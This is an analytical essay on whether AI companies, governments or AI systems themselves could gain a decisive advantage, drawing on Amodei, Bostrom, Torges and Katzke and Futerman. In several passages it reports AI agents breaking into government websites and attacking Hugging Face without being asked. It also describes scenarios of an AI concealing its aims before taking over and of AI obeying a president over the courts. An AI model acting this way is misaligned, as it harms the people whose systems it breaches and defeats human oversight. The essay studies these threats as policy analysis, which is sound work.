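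The government asked for less on September 29, when Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Its main recommendations are internal controls during training, a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties for breaking the commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning their own standards body, to open by early 2027.

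Görgen concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. That seems a fair description of the commitment, but it isn't good evidence that the government had lost control of the companies. The government still had the export powers it had used in June and chose not to demand more.

Officials' lack of information is a bigger limit on their control. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI didn't notice, and researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions. Another OpenAI agent broke into Australia's public health system portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. In both countries, the developer failed to control its AI, and the government depended on someone else to find out.

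These cases suggest dividing s into two powers. A government that can only stop a company prevents it from gaining a decisive advantage, but doesn't gain one for itself. To do that, it must also be able to direct the company's AI, or get equally good AI elsewhere. Suppose that the 80% chance of state control consists of a 50% chance that the government can direct the developer and a 30% chance that it can only stop it. Then:

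state's chance = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%

The developer's chance is still 2.4%. The state's chance has fallen by seven percentage points, and the chance that nobody gains a decisive advantage has risen by the same amount. On the evidence of 2026, the American government is much better at stopping companies than at directing them.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes to strengthen only the government's power to stop a release. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. The law would include safeguards against political favouritism. It could hold back a dangerous product without giving officials the power to decide what a company's AI does.

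### How much governments depend on developers

In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal argues that there is not yet a stable balance between American AI companies and the state. Public money paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. In AI, the federal government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Most of the people who best understand the leading models work for the companies, so a breakthrough could surprise the government.

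The Pentagon depended on Anthropic even while punishing it. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while other contractors stopped using it. In late August, the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in what Judge Lin called an array of sensitive contexts.

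The Pentagon could plan to end this dependence because other companies had models nearly as good. If one company were far enough ahead to have a decisive advantage within reach, the government would have no comparable supplier to switch to. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in that case, which is the one that matters most. Even without another supplier, officials could still arrest executives, cut off a data centre's electricity or send soldiers to guard it, provided they acted before the company's AI could stop them.

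How much control a government has over an AI developer also depends on the country. Segal warns that AI companies could cut off weaker countries from models or computing power during a dispute over taxes or regulation. A small country whose hospitals and ministries run on American AI has hardly any control over the developer, though the developer may have to obey the US government.

In China, according to Segal, there is "little question that the Chinese Communist Party is in command." The party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it, and a policy called military-civil fusion speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. The companies' interests don't always match the party's, but Segal considers their stable relationship a competitive advantage.

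Raising s to 0.95 to represent this, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the developer's chance to 0.6% and raises the state's to 23%. The AI system's chance is still 20%, because the party can dismiss a company's managers but has no similar power over a misaligned AI. To use its authority over companies, the party also needs to know what they are doing. If Graylin is right, Beijing had little idea of what DeepSeek had invented until its model became famous.

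### Torges's estimates

Torges estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and its developers have solved the alignment problem. People count as in control if they can choose civilization's long-run direction and nobody can remove them.

Heads of government take part in the routes that make up most of the 23%. In one of the two likeliest, to which Torges gives a 2–10% chance, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy works with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because Torges expects their own government to notice and step in.

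The June export directive shows that a government can intervene, but it might not notice a problem in time, because even OpenAI missed what its own agents were doing on government websites. Models that developers keep internal are even harder for officials to monitor.

In the background is a 70% chance that some country gains a decisive advantage, which Torges applies to almost every route. The exception is a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, who could share control without any one country defeating the rest. Ignoring that exception, the figures imply that if a country did gain a decisive advantage, the chance of a small group controlling it would be

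23% ÷ 70% = 33%

That leaves roughly a 47% chance that a country gains the advantage without such a group taking control. Torges therefore thinks a nation is more likely to hold the advantage through a wider set of people or institutions than through a tiny group at the top.

These numbers need adjusting before anyone compares them with estimates that include misaligned AI. If the developer has only a 60% chance of controlling its AI, and nothing else changes, the 23% becomes about 14% and the 8% becomes about 5%. The original numbers are also very uncertain, because Torges adds up the midpoints of wide ranges, which come from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The total also excludes the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

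### Leaders and companies working together

A president and a company's leaders can each provide what the other lacks. The president has the armed forces and legal authority, and can keep regulators and prosecutors away from the company. The company has the AI and the people who can change how it behaves. Together they could fill the government with AI that serves them both, and cite national security to keep everyone else from inspecting it. Forethought warns that executives or officials could also use security grounds to demand exclusive access to the best AI.

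Such a coalition removes two safeguards. A government would normally stop a company that was becoming too powerful, and a company can refuse to build what a government shouldn't have, as Anthropic did. If their leaders are on the same side, neither has a reason to interfere. A single value for state control describes this situation badly, because the president may be able to overrule the company but not want to.

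One company's refusal may not be enough to stop a president from using AI to take over the country. If three companies have suitable AI and each independently has an even chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is 12.5%. Even the third-best model could be good enough to control a population without comparable AI, though probably not to overcome a foreign rival that has the best one. A coalition that took over its own country this way could therefore still fall well short of a decisive advantage.

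The partners would also have trouble trusting each other. The company's engineers could secretly train the AI to favour their chief executive, and the president could have the executives arrested once their help was no longer needed. Each side would want proof that the AI would protect it against the other, and getting that proof might involve enough people to expose the plan. If the coalition survived, the partner the AI obeyed in a dispute could get rid of the other.

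### Who the nation is

The American government was divided in the Anthropic dispute. The president gave an order, a judge in California blocked it, and judges in Washington let part of the government's policy continue. Those rulings have effect because officials carry them out. If AI systems did the officials' work and obeyed only the president, a judge's ruling against a presidential order would have no effect.

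Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI removes the human limitations that constrained earlier expansions of presidential power. A president today can't read every file or supervise every official, and has to leave many decisions to people who may disagree. If enough AI systems followed the president's instructions, those instructions could govern millions of decisions a day.

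In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes how this could end in dictatorship. A head of state pushes for the AI in the government and armed forces to be loyal to them personally instead of to the constitution or the law, and later cancels an election. Many of the officials who might have resisted have already lost their jobs to AI, and there may be no good way for the AI systems to report wrongdoing. The country might appear from abroad to have gained a decisive advantage, but most of its citizens would have lost their say in how it was used.

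The elected leader might not be in charge either. In another of Hadshar's scenarios, elections continue, but political parties increasingly automate candidate selection using biased AI from large technology companies. The selected candidates approve of what those companies are doing. Voters choose between offers of better state benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy. People outside the government direct the nation's AI, even though no company has defeated the state and every official may hold office lawfully.

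Amodei worries that automated drones could obey unlawful orders that trained human soldiers would be more likely to question. He proposes that autonomous weapons, and especially the systems directing them, should have to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to senior human commanders. This would preserve some of a democracy's division of power, but the designers would have to decide what the weapons do when a president and a court give conflicting orders. In 2026 two federal courts disagreed about the same Pentagon policy within a month, so an instruction to follow the law would not always have settled what to do.

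## How public arguments change the holder

People who write about the future of AI often name more than one possible winner, which is reasonable because an AI system, a company and a state could each win in different circumstances. But it is a mistake to argue that one of them would win and then draw a conclusion about another.

The five premises of the argument from superior intelligence to decisive power help to show when a change of holder is sound. The change is sound if the writer shows that the new holder would also meet the premises about conversion, command and retention, and unsound if the reasons apply only to the old holder. Suppose someone argues that nobody can control a superintelligence, and that China's government would therefore use one to rule the world. The first claim is a reason to reject the second. If they explained how Chinese developers might keep control where others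 had failed, the argument could work, but they would still need to make the case that Chinese AI could defeat other countries' armed forces.

### From the project to the AI

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world. He argues that this depends mostly on how quickly AI goes from human-level to superintelligence. If that takes days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to be going through it at the same time, but if it takes years, several might be. The holder of the advantage in this chapter is a group of people who have an AI, and Bostrom considers whether a government would notice the group and take it over. In chapter 6, the holder is the AI itself. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that secretly prepares to take control of the world and acts openly once it no longer needs to hide.

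Bostrom tells the reader when he changes the holder from a human organisation to an AI. Towards the end of chapter 5, he lists reasons why a human organisation might not use its advantage to take over. For example, its members might disagree, be unsure of success, or be content with less than everything. He then turns to AI, and mostly thinks the same reasons wouldn't restrain it. In chapter 6, he adds that a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage, but that the system might turn on the project.

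Chapter 6 covers conversion, through skills such as hacking and persuasion, and retention, through secrecy. It doesn't cover command, because Bostrom supposes that the AI wants to take over. He argues for that only in later chapters, where he claims that an AI could have almost any goal and that most goals would give it a reason to gather resources.

### Harmless AI and a dangerous China

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen argues that AI won't decide to kill people, because it is a machine that wants nothing and that people own and control. He says the greatest risk of AI is that China will achieve global dominance in it and the West will not. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling populations and intends to spread that use worldwide, so he says the United States should develop AI as fast as it can.

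Andreessen's two claims are consistent, just as a rifle can be no danger by itself and very dangerous in the hands of an enemy. The second claim depends on the first, because a nation can win only with AI that obeys it.

Andreessen's first claim is weak because he treats the fact that AI isn't alive as proof that people will control it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 weren't alive either, and nobody had asked them to do it. His argument that a lead in AI would turn into decisive advantage is also weak. He describes surveillance and the spread of authoritarian technology, which could do great harm, but he doesn't explain how either would overcome a nuclear power. He also wants open-source AI to spread freely, which would let Chinese developers download the best American open models and make it harder for any country, including his own, to keep a lead.

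### Amodei's ranking of holders

In January 2026 Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. The geniuses are AI systems that can take ten actions for every one anybody else takes. He first asks what goals these systems would have. He thinks they would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. He rejects the claim that training inevitably makes AI seek power, which he considers a vague argument with hidden assumptions. But he thinks AI systems are unpredictable enough that some could become dangerous anyway, perhaps for reasons as odd as believing they are inside a video game.

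He then asks readers to suppose that people have solved this problem and that the geniuses do as they are told. Only after that does he discuss who might use them to seize power, and he ranks the candidates by how much they worry him:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, which has strong AI, an autocratic government and a working surveillance state.
2. Democracies with leading AI, whose safeguards against turning the army on citizens depend on needing many people to carry out orders.
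3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres, which could seize the AI running inside them.
4. AI companies, his own among them, which have the expertise and the users but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Amodei is about as clear as anyone has been about changing the holder. He does it openly, states the new assumption about who is in command, and gives different reasons for each candidate.

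Amodei is less careful about how a company's lead becomes a country's. Early in the essay, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI is running inside Anthropic, but when he turns to military power, he warns that an authoritarian country must not reach the loop first. Assuming that a company's lead is also its country's is fairly safe for China, because the party can direct Chinese companies, but less safe for the United States. Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies with the best AI could contain the autocracies, but companies would own that AI, and within weeks of the essay Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms.

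Anthropic takes the same step in its two scenarios for 2028. It says companies in democratic countries built the tools for "AI dominance", then assigns the advantage to America and its allies. The paper is about export controls and the United States' competition with China, so disputes between a company and its government are mostly outside its scope. But someone who read only this paper could easily think that a company and its government always share an advantage.

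### A plan to slow down

In the January essay, Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI progress or even slow it substantially, and hoped for a slight moderation at most. By September he was arguing that companies must slow down, citing the recent acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face by a large group of OpenAI's agents. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

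In the same essay, Amodei warns of a Chinese lead. Bauschard quotes him as writing that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will risk losing control of their AI, and "even if they avoid those risks" will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard sees a contradiction because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that the same AI will keep obeying the state.

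I think this objection goes a little too far, because the words "even if" mark the change that Bauschard says is missing.

China wins in that sentence only if Chinese developers keep control of their AI. Amodei contrasts them with American companies, which he credits with "carefully preventing" these risks. But elsewhere in the essay he says that incidents like the one at OpenAI have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that prevention is falling behind. The evidence that developers lose control of their AI comes from American companies, yet he applies it more heavily to Chinese ones.

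The plan also has a timing problem. Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. But according to Bauschard, he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Raschka's comparison in December put the best public American model 93 days ahead of the best Chinese open-weight one. If that is the whole lead, democracies can slow down by only about three months, and the rest of the time has to come from an agreement with China or from holding China back.

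Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which matters more than a research lead of a few months. As AI improves, more computing power lets a country run more automated researchers and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. A country with that advantage could slow down, let its rival catch up, and still pull ahead again later.

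Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when the United States can't. If three American companies split the American total equally and China pooled all of its own, each company would still have three times as much as China. That lead is comfortable, though much less so than the ninefold lead of the United States as a whole, and it shrinks further if export controls fail.

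### Who decides the pace

A plan to slow down also needs somebody to run it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei would largely leave this to the AI industry. Karpf believes that Amodei's worries are sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when he proposed the plan. An equal slowdown across all companies would preserve the leader's position.

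Karpf's best argument is about the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn much less will eventually apply for those jobs, and any who earn as much will probably get the money from people invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books.

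Anthropic removed evidence from METR's published assessment, which gives this worry some support because the company decided what outsiders could read. But Amodei isn't relying on goodwill alone, since he asks governments to require other companies to accept evaluators too. He also expects some of the coordination to need government support.

A company that helps write safety rules can make it harder for rivals to overtake it and for the state to restrain it. That influence is far from a decisive advantage, but it does affect the premise about retention. Karpf would rather the government enforced existing law more aggressively, and cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more. In September 2026, such enforcement depended on an administration whose president saw little need for rules.

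### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, reporters in Ireland asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks, and he repeated the slogan on Truth Social. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) describes his attack on the people issuing warnings, and Chitwood (2026) reports his alternative to new rules in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*.

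The slogan doesn't name a winner, but Trump's remarks around it suggest two. The United States wins in his comparison with China, while his remark about guardrails puts the president in charge of the AI. Trump gives no reason to think that a president can command what American companies build, and his administration had spent much of the year failing to get Anthropic to agree to one contract term.

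Aschenbrenner makes a better version of the claim that winning would reduce the risks. He argues that a long lead gives a country time to work on safety. But the lead helps make the AI obey only if the country uses it to slow down at some point, and Trump was arguing against slowing down.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defends the slogan and tries to define winning. A country could win by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks China is ahead in the first contest, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months, and thinks this lead gives China great leverage over developing countries.

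Influence from a popular free model is very different from decisive advantage. A country whose free model is popular everywhere gains influence, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it against that country's wishes. The two goals also conflict. If an American company reached superintelligence first and published the weights, every country with enough chips would have it too, and the United States would have given away its lead. Evidence that China leads in this kind of influence is therefore poor evidence that it could gain a decisive advantage.

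### Giving the decisions away

In November 2026 the argument turned to whether people should deliberately hand power to AI. Axios reported on November 25, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some employees of Anthropic think humanity will let superintelligent AI make important decisions, and in many cases should. The article also cited Amodei's earlier remarks about giving life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

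Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, from AI that governs society. He also said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but it gets blurry when tasks are large. Driving a car involves life-critical decisions, but people can take back control by pressing the brake. If an AI runs a country's power grid or air defences, people might be unable to take back control after a few years without practice. The AI would then meet the premise about retention, even though nobody meant it to govern.

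An AI that gained power this way would not have had to overcome anyone's resistance, at least at first. People would supply the army and the factories themselves, so most of the arguments about conversion would be irrelevant. Wang and Altman's position also leaves open which humans would rule, since "humans in charge" could equally describe a world run by an elected government or by the management of Meta or OpenAI.

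### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied a month later in *The Manhattan Trap* with an argument that, unusually, accepts the racers' assumptions. They suppose that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that racing is extremely dangerous if these assumptions are true.

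The first danger is war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, which is hard to do with enormous data centres. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, in which case the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. If rivals could steal the AI, they would have less reason to bomb the project, but the United States would lose its lead.

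Losing control of the AI is the second danger. Katzke and Futerman think that only a very fast jump in capability would give one state a decisive advantage, because rivals could match a gradual improvement. But a fast jump also leaves the least time to develop ways to control the AI, and an AI that can defeat every army is the most dangerous kind to lose control of.

The third danger is that a race to protect democracy from Chinese autocracy could end democracy in the United States, because whoever directs an AI that can overpower foreign armies can probably overpower domestic opponents too.

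Katzke and Futerman start with a nation holding the advantage, then move to an AI system and then to a small group. The move to the small group is sound as long as the AI obeys the group. The move to the AI system needs more care, because a state might owe its advantage to AI combined with its own factories and soldiers, which an escaped AI would leave behind. Katzke and Futerman partly address this by pointing out that such an AI would be valuable to an army largely because it could act without human help. An AI that the army had already put in charge of its weapons wouldn't need to acquire any.

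### Why a country might race anyway

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of the system. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers the result, whether Chinese domination or a loss of control, as bad as losing control of its own system. It therefore builds, because it considers that the smaller risk.

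The example counts only one of the three dangers. Add a 10% chance of war and a 5% chance that somebody uses the AI to seize power at home. The chance of avoiding all three is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 77%

so building carries a 23% chance of disaster, and holding back is slightly better. The example also assumes that China's choice doesn't depend on America's. If each country would hold back as long as the other did, the 20% could fall a long way.

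Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Here is what a country gets in their example, depending on what its rival does:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Here a country does best by copying its rival. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is better when

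10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means that p must be greater than 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections wouldn't have to be perfect to provide that much confidence.

The result depends almost entirely on the value of winning the race alone, which is only 2 because of the three dangers. A government that thought it could control its AI, avoid a war and remain a democracy might put the value at 9. It would then hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too. At 12, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

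People who favour racing can therefore object either that developers may learn to control superintelligence in time, which would raise the value of winning, or that a rival would build it anyway, which would lower p.

Amadori and colleagues collect statements of the first kind. In 2023 OpenAI aimed to solve the core problems of controlling superintelligence within four years, and said it was optimistic but might not succeed. It disbanded the team responsible within a year. In 2025 Amodei bet that researchers would be able to diagnose problems reliably by looking inside advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which means 2030 at the earliest. He also thought that AI equal to a country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, this method would become reliable years after such AI arrived, though other methods might work sooner.

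The second reply is stronger. In January Amodei wrote that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies stopped, the autocracies would carry on. He saw no way to enforce an agreement. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI, which would make inspections practical. That looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now, because the companies closest to recursive self-improvement use largely the same models for customers and for research. An inspector would have to check what the computers were doing as well as count them.

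The claim that somebody else would build superintelligence is a reason to race only if it matters who builds it. If no developer could control a superintelligence, an American one would be as deadly as a Chinese one, and racing to build it first would only make the disaster happen sooner.

### Whether both sides share one belief

Some critics think the people who want to race and the people who want to stop have more in common than either group admits. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, in *The TESCREAL bundle*. The acronym stands for seven movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics, which treated intelligence as something to measure and increase. In their view, people who promise that superintelligence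 will build a paradise and people who warn that it will kill everyone belong to the same tradition. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a similar complaint about enthusiasts and doomsayers in their 2025 book *The AI Con*.

The texts support much of this. Andreessen begins his essay by praising intelligence as the source of nearly everything good in civilisation. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that having many incredibly smart entities would be "a source of a lot of power in many different ways." Yudkowsky and Soares describe a city owned by mice, and Amodei also uses mice when he compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. The people on both sides of Amodei's war would be equally clever, so his comparison works only if the AI obeys the country that has it.

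Amadori and colleagues noticed the same agreement between their dominance and extinction doctrines, though they didn't mean it as a criticism. Both doctrines can appear in one document. Amadori and colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for the claim that a country with superintelligence could be overwhelming, and also for the claim that an all-out attempt to build it would probably end in loss of control. Both claims can be true, because the first is about a country that has succeeded and the second is about the chance of success.

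But a shared belief about conversion is only one of five premises. Andreessen thinks people will always control AI because it has no wishes of its own, so he wants to build it as fast as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could control a superintelligence built with present methods, so they want a ban. Treating these views as a single ideology hides the disagreement that matters most for policy. Even if a belief originated in eugenics, that wouldn't make it false, though it would be a fair reason to look hard at how its supporters define intelligence.

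The people criticized have responded in different ways. Andreessen cheerfully adopted the label, calling himself a "TESCREAList" on his social media profile. The writer Ozy Brennan replied in the magazine Asterisk that the label lumps together people who disagree about a great deal. Amodei complains about "quasi-religious" thinking among people who believe doom is inevitable, which is close to what Gebru and Torres say about the whole field. Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of AI workers doesn't require any of them to be smarter than a person, so it stands even if the critics are right about superintelligence.

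Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of general AI already concentrates power in the companies that build it and harms marginalised groups. On their account, the companies gain this power through ordinary money and influence, and don't need a superintelligence or a lead over anyone. They also argue that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps the companies avoid responsibility. They would prefer researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which people can test properly.
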